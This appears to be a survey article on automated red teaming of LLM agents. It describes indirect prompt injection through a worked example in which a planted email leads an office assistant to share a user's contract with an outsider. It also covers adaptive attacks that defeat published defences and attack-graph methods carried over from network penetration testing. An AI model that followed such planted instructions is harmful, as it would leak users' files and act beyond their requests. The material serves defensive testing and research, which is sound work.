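# Encoding attacker domain knowledge into automated testing of LLM agents

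## What is being tested, and what counts as attacker knowledge?

Automated red teaming of LLM agents means running a program that attacks an AI system on its owner's behalf, to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. It can read mail, open files, browse the web or run code, so it can change things outside the conversation. Test programs differ in how much of human attackers' knowledge they contain. Some include written expertise, such as a catalogue of known tricks or a graph showing which attack steps make others possible. Others start with very little and search, trying candidate attacks and keeping those that come closest to working. Expertise takes effort to write down and may be wrong or out of date, while search needs many runs of the agent and may keep finding the same weakness.

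### How text can redirect an agent

Suppose an office assistant has four tools, which let it read the user's mail, list the user's files, share a file with another person and send mail. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of such systems, describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state. Here the model selects the mail tool, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the messages to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then chooses the next step based on this longer text. The loop ends when the task is complete, the budget runs out or the model refuses to continue.

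Suppose one message comes from an outsider and contains an instruction to share a contract from the user's files with an outside address. The user never asked for this, but the assistant has the tools to do it, and the instruction arrives in the same stream of text as the user's request. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant lists the files, finds the contract, shares it, and may still deliver a good summary.

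This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing a retrieved page comes close to executing a stranger's code. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "agent hijacking". In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI places it in a long line of security problems that arise when systems fail to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

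Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, the paper behind the PIAtlas catalogue of injection techniques, give a formal version. The model receives a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's standing instructions, u the user's message and d the data: mails, files, tool results. It should follow s and u and treat d as material to work on. The attacker inserts a text x into one of the data segments and looks for the x that maximises

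Pr[ Judge(R, O) = true ],

where R is the response to the altered context, O is the attacker's objective, and Judge decides whether R achieves O. A probability appears because the same input can produce different outputs. (In direct injection the attacker writes x into the user's message instead. A jailbreak is a different thing again: it attacks the model's own safety training, and needs no developer or user instruction to override.)

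The attacker here needs no access to the model or the user's account, only a place to put text that the agent will read. A tester can't try every possible text, because there are 10<sup>250</sup> texts of 50 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Every test method therefore needs a way to choose which texts to try, and using attacker knowledge is one way.

### The parts of a test

An automated test has five parts. The target is the agent, with its model, tools, data and any defences. An attack generator writes the injected text. Placement determines where that text goes, such as the body of an email or a file name. A success check determines whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and an attempt budget limits the number of attempts. In the office example, the success check is simple in principle, because a program can check the sharing settings after the run to determine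 whether the outside address has access to the contract.

Most research on these tests uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an environment built for this purpose. It simulates four settings, which are an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools and a state, meaning the stored emails, bookings or transactions that the tools read and change. A user task is an ordinary request. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The first version had 40 user and 6 injection tasks in the workspace, 21 and 5 in Slack, 20 and 7 in travel, and 16 and 9 in banking, which makes 629 pairs. A later version has 949.

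Placeholders in the data mark where injected text can go. AgentDojo also stores the tool calls that solve each user task, so a tester can put the attack where the agent will look. After the run, a short program inspects the state and returns yes or no on whether the agent completed the injected task. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a second language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. A "no" is ambiguous because the agent may have resisted the injection, or may have followed it and then failed at the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes one way to check, which is to give the agent the injection task openly, as if the user had asked for it, and see whether it can do it.

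The environment also reflects the judgment of whoever chose its injection tasks. CAISI's staff fixed several bugs in AgentDojo and then added three attacker goals it had lacked: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out user data in bulk, and phishing everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently got the agent to follow the malicious instructions for all three. Without those goals, no attack generator would have revealed these weaknesses, however good it was.

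### Two ways to count success

The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), commonly calculated over either scenarios or executed tests. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which presents a test program that works through the PIAtlas catalogue, uses scenarios, each a pair of a user task and an injection task. Its ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of all executed tests that bring about the intended harm. Its program generates its own combinations of goal, method and location, so there is no fixed list of scenarios to divide by.

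The two rates can differ widely. For example, suppose two testers each run 200 tests on the same ten scenarios. Tester A runs 20 tests on each scenario and succeeds exactly once on each of eight scenarios. Tester B spends 150 tests on two easy scenarios and succeeds 100 times, but the 50 tests left for the other eight all fail.

| | Scenarios broken | Successful tests | ASR per scenario | ASR per test |
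|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 200 | 80% | 4% |
| Tester B | 2 of 10 | 100 of 200 | 20% | 50% |

An owner who wants to know where the agent is weak learns more from A. Someone estimating how often a typical attempt succeeds might prefer B's second figure, provided the attempts resemble real ones. A per-scenario rate from one paper can't be meaningfully compared with a per-test rate from another.

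Even when the denominator is fixed, the success rate depends on how many attempts each attack gets. CAISI tried each attack once on five injection tasks and measured an average success rate of 57% against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. With 25 attempts, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had independently had a 57% chance on each try, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 tries, so some cases must have been far harder than others. The average also combined harms of very different severity, since one task involved an innocuous email and another ended in deleted files and a ransom demand.

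### What the tester sees, and whether the attack adapts

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge beyond the ability to query it. Grey-box covers the range between. Because an agent's run includes intermediate steps, access also depends on how much of the run the tester can see. In *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a grey-box tester observes the agent's output at every step, while a black-box tester gets only the final output and a signal of success or failure. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes its method as grey-box because it records which tools the agent calls, and in what order.

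Papers use the term "black-box" differently. Damianakis and Psounis apply it to AutoPI, but AutoPI reads the transcript of each run, including tool calls and tool outputs, which is grey-box access by Wang and colleagues' definition. The difference matters in practice because, in the office example, a tester who sees only the final summary cannot tell whether the assistant ignored the planted instruction or listed the files and then stopped. The second case is a near miss worth pursuing. Owners testing their own agents can normally record the steps, so grey-box access is the natural setting for them.

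A fixed test replays attacks written beforehand, while an adaptive attack changes in response to how the target behaves. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading fixed tests can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On AgentDojo, standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that mark or repeat trusted text, but an adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time. CAISI saw a similar increase when it tested attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on user tasks held back from the development work. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest attack that red teamers developed for that model succeeded in 81%.

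Part of such a gap can come from the number of attempts. In the AutoPI experiments, AgentDojo's standard attack, used once, broke 10.4% of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B, while a search that kept rewriting it broke 68.2%, with up to 601 attempts per scenario. Repeating the original text would have added little, because the target ran at a setting that gives nearly the same output each time. Varying the text without feedback might have added more, but the comparison does not separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of feedback. The gap was small on Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, where the standard attack broke 4.1% of 97 sampled scenarios and the best of four adaptive attackers broke 6.2%.

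### Five kinds of attacker knowledge

The term "attacker knowledge" covers at least five different things that a tester brings to the run. It is separate from access, which concerns what the tester can observe during the run.

| Knowledge of | What it tells the tester | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| the target | which tools and data exist | outsiders can write to the mailbox; one tool shares files |
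| cause and effect | which step enables which | listing the files supplies the name that sharing needs |
| techniques | how to build an injected text | text can imitate a message from a trusted source |
| strategy | when to persist, switch or give up | after repeated failures by mail, try a shared document |
| consequences | what is worth attacking | a leaked contract matters more than a stray greeting |

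A test program can have detailed knowledge of one kind and little of the others. AutoPI has a detailed stock of techniques, 132 at the finest level, but takes its goals and placements from the benchmark. PIAtlas itself covers only how the injected text is built, and leaves out the delivery route, the attacker's goal and the method of finding the text. Attack graphs represent knowledge of cause and effect, and penetration testers used them on computer networks long before LLM agents existed. Dehghantanha draws a small one for agents, in which each link is labeled with the technique it uses and the condition it depends on.

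ASPIRE, a program by He and colleagues, stores several kinds of attacker knowledge separately. Before any attack, it reads the agent's tool descriptions and notes which tools bring in outside content and which can do damage. It uses these notes to derive possible consequences, and keeps a list of injection methods alongside them. A separate memory carries strategic lessons from one run to the next, such as when to abandon an approach that has stopped producing anything new. This memory excludes finished attack texts because, He and colleagues argue, concrete attacks often transfer poorly between agents.

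Generic search, at the opposite end of the scale, tries, scores and varies candidates without any explicit model of attacks or of the target. Few methods sit at either end. VeriGrey is a search method, but it starts with a hand-written template and rewrites it so that the attacker's task looks like a necessary step in the user's own, a strategy based on human insight into what fools a model. PIMiner, the system of Wang and colleagues, starts with an empty strategy library and fills it from its own successes and failures, so its expertise is explicit but not supplied by people. AutoPI works from a catalogue and then refines failed attempts by search. In practice, it is therefore more useful to ask which kinds of knowledge a method has and where they came from.

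Three criteria help to judge whether attacker knowledge is worth including. The first is coverage, the share of a stated set of techniques, tools or consequences, for example, that testing reaches. An item may count as covered once it has been tested, or only once an attack involving it has succeeded, as Damianakis and Psounis require.

The second is brittleness, or how badly the tester does when the supplied knowledge is wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a small example of this on GPT-4o. An attack that addressed the model and the user in neutral terms succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Using the correct names for both raised the success rate to 47.7%, while getting one name wrong lowered it to about 23%.

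The third is ageing, the loss of value as models and defences change. Two years later, the same attack, with the right names, broke 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. The fall suggests ageing but doesn't show how fast it happens, because the models differ in more than age and the benchmark had grown.

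## How did penetration testing write attacker knowledge down for machines?

Penetration testing is red teaming applied to computer networks. Most intrusions take several steps. An attacker gains control of one machine, uses it to reach another, and collects passwords or access rights along the way. In the 1990s, scanners could already list each machine's weak points, but not how they combine. To compute the combinations, researchers described each attack step by its preconditions, which must be true before an attacker can take the step, and its effects, which become true afterwards.

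### A network of three machines

Suppose a company has a web server that anyone can reach over the internet, an office computer that accepts connections only from the web server, and a database server that trusts the office computer. The company wants to know whether an outsider could copy its customer records. A tester can describe the possible steps in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard notation of automated planning. Without their empty parameter lists, four actions look like this:

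```
(:action take-over-web
  :precondition (web-reachable)
  :effect (controls-web))

(:action read-login
  :precondition (controls-web)
  :effect (knows-login))

(:action enter-office
  :precondition (and (controls-web) (knows-login))
  :effect (controls-office))

(:action copy-records
  :precondition (controls-office)
  :effect (has-records))
```

A second file gives the starting facts, here only *web-reachable*, and the goal, *has-records*. A planner is a general-purpose program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. For this network it returns a plan of four steps:

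| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | web-reachable |
| 1 | take-over-web | web-reachable, controls-web |
| 2 | read-login | web-reachable, controls-web, knows-login |
| 3 | enter-office | web-reachable, controls-web, knows-login, controls-office |
| 4 | copy-records | all of these and has-records |

All the security knowledge is in the actions and the starting facts, and the planner works out the route from them. If the tester adds a fifth action, such as tricking an employee into opening a file on the office computer, the planner will find a shorter route with no other changes.

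### Graphs that a program builds and trees that a person writes

In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories proposed generating such routes automatically. Their system takes three inputs. Attack templates describe generic steps and the conditions they require, such as a particular operating system version. A configuration file describes the machines, their software and the links between them. An attacker profile records what the attacker starts with, such as an automated toolkit or physical access to a machine.

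The program can start at the goal and work backwards. It looks for templates whose result matches the goal, fills in particular users and machines, and treats the conditions of those steps as new goals. In the example, it would begin with *has-records*, find *copy-records*, and look for ways to control the office computer. This search produces an attack graph, in which nodes are stages of an attack and edges are the steps between them.

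Each edge can carry a probability of success, which Phillips and Swiler suggested estimating from expert opinion, incident statistics or experiments. If the steps succeed independently, a path with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>k</sub> succeeds with probability p<sub>1</sub> × … × p<sub>k</sub>. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log(p<sub>1</sub> × … × p<sub>k</sub>) = (−log p<sub>1</sub>) + … + (−log p<sub>k</sub>).

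The most likely attack is therefore the shortest path through the graph when each edge has length −log p, and ordinary route-finding algorithms can find it. Since the probabilities would be rough guesses, Phillips and Swiler advised looking at all the nearly shortest paths, not only the shortest. They also expected the program to combine known steps into attacks that nobody had described. The method was still a design at that point, and they had not generated a graph of realistic size from even 10 or 20 templates.

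An attack tree looks similar but records how an analyst expects steps to combine. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into subgoals, joined by "and" or "or", until only single steps remain. A program then calculates how costs and probabilities carry up the tree. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, a survey of automated attack planning, points out that this takes less computation but cannot find attacks that arise from unforeseen combinations of steps. Suppose the analyst in the example knows all four steps but thinks of the database only as something to attack directly. The tree will lack the route through the office computer, and the program cannot add it. This limit applies to trees written by hand. Wideł, Audinot and Fila (2019) survey methods that create trees partly automatically, where the system model behind the tree determines which combinations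 appear.

### Why the graphs grew too large

Oleg Sheyner and colleagues addressed completeness in a 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. They used model checking, which tests whether any run of a formal model can violate a stated property. A model checker normally returns one violation as a counterexample, but they modified theirs to return every violation in a graph. Their property was that an intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine without setting off an alarm, so each violation was a successful, undetected attack. They proved that the graph contains every such attack the model allows, and only states that lie on a successful attack path.

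Sheyner and colleagues' test network had two target machines, a firewall, an intrusion detection system and four kinds of attack step. Describing it took 91 true-or-false facts. Each combination of values for those facts is a state, so there were 2<sup>91</sup>, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, possible states. An intruder could reach only 101 of them, and the tool finished in about five seconds. The researchers then added two machines, four attack steps, and more weaknesses and firewall settings. The number of reachable states rose to 6,190, and the tool took two hours, nearly all of it to build the graph after model checking.

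They also showed how an owner can use such a graph to compare sensors before buying them. They gave each step an arbitrary probability of detection and computed that an intruder using the best strategy would remain undetected with probability 0.2. A sensor on the traffic between the two machines cut this to 0.025, while a sensor on the database machine cut it only to 0.16.

The growth comes mostly from steps that can happen in any order. In the three-machine example, five facts allow 32 states, but the attacker passes through only five because each step needs the one before. If an attacker could take over ten machines in any order, each of the 1,024 subsets of those machines would be a reachable state, and with twenty machines there would be more than a million.

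Paul Ammann and colleagues avoided this in 2002 by assuming that an attacker never loses an ability once gained. Under this monotonicity assumption, no step can block another, so the order of steps doesn't matter and the program need not store states. It starts with the initial facts, adds the effects of every action whose preconditions hold, and repeats this until no new facts appear. With n facts and m actions, every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the program makes at most (n + 1) × m checks. The graph needs one node per fact and one per action, which is about 40 nodes for the twenty machines instead of a million.

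The assumption is often reasonable, since a stolen password usually stays stolen, but it excludes steps that backfire. Suppose that reading the login data crashes the web server. In PDDL the tester would add *(not (controls-web))* and *(not (web-reachable))* to the effects of *read-login*, and the planner would correctly report that no plan exists. A monotone model cannot express the loss, so it still produces the four-step attack. Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis* that the restriction drastically simplifies the computation but rules out attacks that may crash the machine the attacker needs.

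### Rules instead of templates

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) replaced templates with logical rules. Under one typical rule, an attacker can run programs on a machine if the attacker can reach a network service on it that has a remotely exploitable flaw. The rules are written in Datalog, a simple logic language in which a program derives new facts from old ones and never withdraws any, so monotonicity is built in. In the thesis *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis*, Ou (2005) argued that this purely declarative form makes it easy to bring in data from other tools.

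Experts write a short set of general rules about how attacks work, while scanners and public databases supply the facts about particular machines and flaws. MulVAL could reason about 84% of the Red Hat Linux bugs in OVAL, a public collection of machine-readable vulnerability definitions. Once it had the data, it analysed networks of thousands of machines in seconds. It also found a policy violation on a real network with hundreds of users, which the administrators then dealt with.

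*MulVAL* and similar tools deduce possible attacks from existing vulnerability data, so an error in the scanner's data becomes an error in the attack graph. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on generating attack paths for cyber defence exercises, stresses that these tools don't check whether anyone can exploit the vulnerabilities.

### Plans that a testing tool can carry out

Mark Boddy and colleagues brought attack modelling into automated planning in 2005. They modelled insider attacks, including physical actions such as looking over someone's shoulder. Hoffmann recounts that their model was a benchmark in the 2008 International Planning Competition.

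Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) connected planning to actual attacks in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, first presented in 2010. They worked at or with Core Security, whose product Core Impact contained many exploits (programs that take advantage of particular weaknesses) and a record of what each one needed to work. A converter turned these records into PDDL actions and the results of a network scan into starting facts. An outside planner computed the attack, and Core Impact then executed it.

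Their actions were far more detailed than those in the three-machine example. A typical action required the attacker to control a source machine that could reach the target on a certain port, and the target to run a certain service on a certain version of an operating system. The action gave the attacker control of the target and increased the elapsed time by an amount taken from measured averages, so that the planner could search for the fastest attack. Each supported operating system needed its own version of the action, so nearly 300 remote exploits became about 1,800 actions, in a file of up to 28,000 lines.

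Even so, the planner found an attack on a network of 480 machines in 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop, because it searched for one route instead of building the whole graph. In one published example, it chained five exploits to reach a machine deep inside the network.

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues presented their approach as free of the monotonicity assumption, since a planner can handle actions that take something away. Hoffmann observed that none of their published actions do this. He also noticed that once the network and the machine configurations are fixed, each action only moves the attacker from one controlled machine to another, so planning an attack on a single target is the same as finding the shortest path in a graph. Core Security still had reasons to use a planner, including lower development costs and the freedom to add richer actions later, but the case for planning over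 simple graph search depends on those richer actions.

Evidence from realistic networks has remained limited. In *Automated Penetration Testing*, Skandylas and Asplund (2024) reported a lack of research showing how plans from attack graphs carry over to real tests. They attributed this partly to the fact that most research had automated the choice of attacks but left out the decisions a tester makes when something unexpected happens.

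### What the attacker does not know

The plan in the three-machine example depends on knowing in advance that the web server stores a login, which an outsider would not know. Classical planning assumes that the network is fully known and that every action has a guaranteed result, and neither assumption holds in practice. To compensate, Core Impact first scanned thoroughly and gave the planner the most plausible configuration of each machine. It also included each exploit's success rate in the "time" that the planner minimised, so an unreliable exploit counted as a slow one.

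Hoffmann had earlier worked with Carlos Sarraute and Olivier Buffet on a more faithful model, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Instead of one known state, it has a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Some actions only gather information. After an action a and an observation o, the new probability of a state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

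The sum gives the probability of having arrived in s′, and the first factor raises or lowers it according to how likely the observation is in s′. Suppose the web server runs version A, B or C with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and only A has the weakness. A scan can distinguish C from the other two but cannot distinguish A from B. If it rules out C, the probability of A rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The solution of a POMDP is therefore a policy that prescribes the next action for each belief the attacker may hold, and it can include a scan when the information is worth the time.

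The number of configurations the belief has to cover grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each machine has ten possible configurations, three machines have 1,000 joint configurations and ten machines have ten billion. In the experiments that Hoffmann reports, models with more than one machine were infeasible. He and his co-workers solved the problem for single machines and assembled the results into an attack on the network. Someone also has to supply the initial probabilities, and Hoffmann considered it a wide-open question where to get them.

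Hoffmann proposed a compromise, the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the attacker sees the state but actions succeed only with some probability. The tester drops the precondition "the server runs version A" and gives the exploit a success probability of, for example, 0.3. This is much easier to compute, and companies such as Core Security already have the statistics. But in this model, an attacker who tries the exploit ten times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 97%, even if the server runs version B and the exploit can never work. Hoffmann therefore suggested allowing each exploit only once per machine. That rule suits conventional software, where repeating an exploit usually gives the same result, better than LLM agents, which may respond differently to the same text. The MDP also ignores what a failure reveals about similar exploits.

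Speicher and colleagues extended the MDP to include the possibility of harm to the attacker. In their example, an exploit succeeds with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and crashes the target with probability 0.01.

Hoffmann's survey classifies all these models by how they treat the attacker's uncertainty and how freely their actions can interact. He thought such tools were mainly useful in practice for showing security staff where to look in an overwhelmingly large system. For that purpose, a list of attacks has to be accurate, since every false lead wastes someone's time. Finding no attack in a model also doesn't show that the network is safe, because even the exhaustive graphs of Sheyner and colleagues contain only the attacks that their four kinds of step make possible.

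### From exploits to observed behaviour

Besides exploits, attackers often use ordinary administration tools and valid passwords once they are inside a network. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, records such behaviour in ATT&CK, a public catalogue based on reports of real intrusions. ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, meaning the purpose they serve, such as obtaining credentials or moving to another machine. Security teams use it for adversary emulation, in which they imitate known attackers to see whether the defenders notice.

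ATT&CK supplies a shared vocabulary, but its entries are written for human readers. A planner also needs each technique's preconditions (what must be true before it can work) and effects (what it changes). In 2016 Andy Applebaum and colleagues at MITRE described CALDERA, a program that encodes techniques as actions with preconditions and effects. It starts from a machine that the attacker already controls and emulates what happens next. In each cycle, it updates its model of the network, finds the actions that are currently possible, builds plans that begin with them, scores the plans, and executes only the first action of the best one.

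CALDERA handles incomplete knowledge by replanning after every step. In the three-machine example, it would not need to know at the start that the web server holds a login. It could search the server, record whatever it found, and plan again. Because it doesn't maintain probabilities over all possible networks, it avoids the heavy computation a POMDP requires, but it also can't calculate the expected value of a scan as a POMDP can.

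ATT&CK records behaviour that people have seen, so CALDERA can combine known techniques in new orders but has no action for a technique nobody has reported or encoded.

### The cost of writing and maintaining the actions

Every method described so far depends on someone keeping its inputs correct. Phillips and Swiler expected that building configuration files by hand would be "tedious, time-consuming and error-prone", and proposed collecting the data with software running on each machine. Core Security generated its actions from its exploit records, so updating the actions became part of maintaining the product.

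Speicher and colleagues derived most of their model from a network scanner and a public vulnerability database, and entered only the network's layout by hand. But automatic conversion can add errors. The database recorded that a flaw damages a machine's integrity, but not whether it gives the attacker full control or allows only lesser tampering. They treated every such flaw as giving full control, so some of the attacks their model finds may be impossible.

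Another response is to do without a model of what each exploit does. Schwartz (2018) argued in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* that software and exploits change too quickly for anyone to keep such models accurate. His program learned by trial and error in a simulated network, given only the network's layout and the available scans and exploits. It found optimal attack paths, but was practical only for small networks with few actions. The simulator still needed rules for which exploits succeed, so part of the modelling had moved into the simulator.

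Language models can write the actions. *CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) gives a language model a short public description from the CVE list, the standard register of known software vulnerabilities, and asks for a complete set of PDDL actions that leads from the exposed system to the damage. The prompt limits what the attacker may have at the start, outlines the usual stages of an attack, and gives detailed rules, such as that each action must be a single realistic step. It may also include up to two examples by experts and a template.

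A conventional planner then checks the result. If the PDDL contains a syntax error or the planner finds no plan, the program returns the error message to the language model, which gets up to three attempts to correct the PDDL. Cui and colleagues tested this on 21 vulnerabilities for which experts had written reference models. They used six language models, each with twelve combinations of examples, template and error feedback.

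| Average over twelve configurations | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax | 86.9% | 39.7% |
| Planner finds a plan | 78.6% | about one third |
| Language model judges the content correct | 93.1% | more than 20% |

Error feedback helped most consistently, raising the share with correct syntax by up to 49 percentage points and the share with a plan by up to 41. Examples and templates had mixed effects and cost more. A median run with GPT-5.5 took about 85 seconds, a small fraction of the time an expert would need.

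The 93.1% is harder to interpret because it comes from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, acting as the expert. Only 53.8% of GPT-5.5's results passed a separate check that compares the meaning of the texts numerically. DeepSeek-R1 also approved more results than the planner could solve. If the approval and solve rates cover the same outputs, at least 14.5% of those outputs were approved even though no plan existed for them.

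Finding a plan is also weak evidence that the generated actions are correct, because the program builds the starting facts from those same actions. A plan shows that the actions fit together, but they may still misdescribe the real vulnerability. The feedback loop checks only syntax and whether a plan exists, so it doesn't catch such errors.

CVE2AP also handles one vulnerability at a time, and Cui and colleagues leave chains of vulnerabilities to future work. Attack graphs and planners are most useful for such chains, but a planner can build them only if separately generated actions use the same names for the same facts. It will not connect an action that produces *controls-web* to one that requires *web-server-compromised*.

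## How can an attack graph be built for an LLM agent?

An attack graph for an LLM agent can use tools in place of exploits, because tools also have preconditions and effects. For example, a file-sharing tool needs a file name and a recipient's address, and after it runs, the recipient can open the file. A tester can describe each tool once and reuse the description for every agent that has it. PDDL allows the same kind of reuse across networks, since it keeps the preconditions and effects of actions separate from any particular network, as *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) notes.

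Attack graphs for agents differ from those for networks mainly in who takes the steps. On a network, the attacker runs the exploit, which normally works if the target has the right weakness. With an agent, the attacker only plants text, and the model decides whether to call a tool. According to *ChainFuzzer* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in chains of tools, the model chooses tools and their arguments during the run, so the sequence of calls can vary even when the inputs are similar. A link between two tools in the graph therefore means only that the second call can follow the first.

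### Working backwards from a shared contract

In the office example, the steps that matter for the theft of the contract are these:

| Step | What it needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends a mail | the user's address | planted text in the mailbox |
| The assistant reads the mail | a user request that involves the mailbox | planted text and an outside address in the context |
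| The assistant lists the files | the model's decision to do so | file names in the context |
| The assistant shares a file | a file name, an address and the model's decision to do so | access to the file for the addressee |

Starting from the harm and asking at each point what could have supplied the missing condition gives a small graph:

```
outsider can open the contract
  <- share file
       <- outside address     <- read mail (planted text)
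       <- name of the file    <- list files
                              <- read mail (a message that names it)
       <- model decides to share
```

The backward walk reveals a shorter route, because an ordinary message may already mention the contract by name, in which case the assistant doesn't need to list the files. It also highlights where each piece of information comes from. If outsiders can share documents with the user, listing the files brings those documents' titles into the context, and an attacker can plant text in a title just as in an email.

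A program can check most of these conditions before any test, such as whether the assistant has a sharing tool and whether that tool accepts outside addresses. It cannot check the model's decision without running the agent. Phillips and Swiler's idea of putting a probability on each edge is also harder to apply here, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose the model follows the planted text half the time when it could list the files, and half the time when it could share one. If the steps were independent, the attack would succeed in a quarter of runs. But a single decision about whether to follow the text may in effect settle both steps, in which case the rate is closer to a half. The first step may also cause the model to refuse everything that follows. The tester would have to measure the success rate of each step given the steps before it, or of the whole path.

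Even without probabilities, an owner can use the graph to decide where to intervene. Dehghantanha marks defences on a similar threat graph, where a content filter or a validation step can block an edge. In the office example, a rule that stops the sharing tool from accepting outside addresses cuts every route to this harm, whatever the model outputs. Tracing backwards also helps after an incident. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) presents Agent-BOM, a graph that combines an agent's configuration with records of its runs. An auditor starts at a suspicious action, follows the edges back to untrusted input or a corrupted memory, and then forward to find what else was affected.

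### Rules about agents in MulVAL

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, the rule-based network tool, to applications in which several LLM agents work together. The analyst first describes the application as a list of facts: which agent takes the user's request, which one delivers the result, which agents pass data to each other, and which exchange data with the internet or a mail server.

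Next, the program looks up the language model behind each agent in a database of known attacks. No suitable database existed, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. Each record lists an attack, the exact model version it worked on, its category in two public catalogues (OWASP's list of LLM risks and MITRE ATLAS), the kinds of tool involved, and the success rate if the source reported one. At publication, the database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks.

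MulVAL then combines these facts with rules about how attacks on agents work. With simplified names, one rule reads:

```
injectable(Agent) :-
    takes_user_input(Agent),
    runs_on(Agent, Model),
    known_attack(Model, malicious_link),
    lacks(Agent, input_sanitisation).
```

The first line holds if all the lines below it hold. Further rules use *injectable* as a condition, and so the graph grows.

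In one case study, three agents plan a trip. The first extracts the destination and dates from the request, the second researches the city online, and the third writes the itinerary. The attacker slips a recommendation for a website into the request. The research agent visits the site, reads hidden text there, and passes on a false tip, so the itinerary sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The attack graph has one rule for each agent: the first is open to injection, so the second acts beyond its task, and as a result the third misinforms the user.

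Finally, the program ranks agents and paths by risk. An agent's score is the number of its connections multiplied by the success rate in the database. To score a path, the program multiplies the scores of the conditions at each step. Where several rules lead to the same result, it uses the highest score.

Gandhi and colleagues attacked both of their test applications, the trip planner and an email responder, and ATAG's graphs reproduced every attack. This shows that the notation can express such attacks, but it is weak evidence that ATAG would find new ones, because the rules closely follow the two scenarios. For instance, the email rules include separate conclusions for fetching a malicious email, putting an agent under stress and misclassifying a message, which are the stages of the attack the researchers had planned.

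The rules can also miss attacks. In the email responder, an orchestrating agent takes the user's request and other agents fetch, sort and answer the mail. The planted text arrives by mail, but every later step in the graph depends on the orchestrator being open to injection and lacking input sanitisation. If the owner added a filter that checked only the user's requests, the attack would disappear from the graph, although the malicious mail would still get through. The attack would also disappear from the graph if the owner switched to a model with no records in the database.

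### Inferring the links from tool descriptions

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, had a language model build the graph. They studied personal agents that work across many services, such as mail, payments, file storage and smart-home devices. They count it as a failure when the user makes a harmless request that the agent could complete safely, but the agent causes harm that the user neither asked for nor authorised. This definition is wider than indirect prompt injection because the harm can come from misused tools or information reaching the wrong people, as well as from text planted by an attacker.

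The attacking model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the description of each tool t and writes down three sets: its preconditions P(t), its effects E(t) and the harms H(t) that those effects could enable. It then judges which effects can satisfy which preconditions. The graph, called HarmFlow, has a link

t<sub>i</sub> → t<sub>j</sub> whenever some effect in E(t<sub>i</sub>) can establish some precondition in P(t<sub>j</sub>).

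Creating a document, for example, satisfies a sharing tool's need for an existing document, but reading one does not give the agent permission to change who can see it. A link requires only one satisfied precondition, so the tool's other preconditions may still be unmet.

To design a test, X-AgentRed picks a type of harm and a tool that can cause it. It then walks backward through the graph, moving each time to a random tool that links to the current one, up to a maximum length. Reversing the walk gives a sequence of tools that ends in possible harm. For the office assistant, the walk might start at *share file* and step back to *list files*, which supplies the file name.

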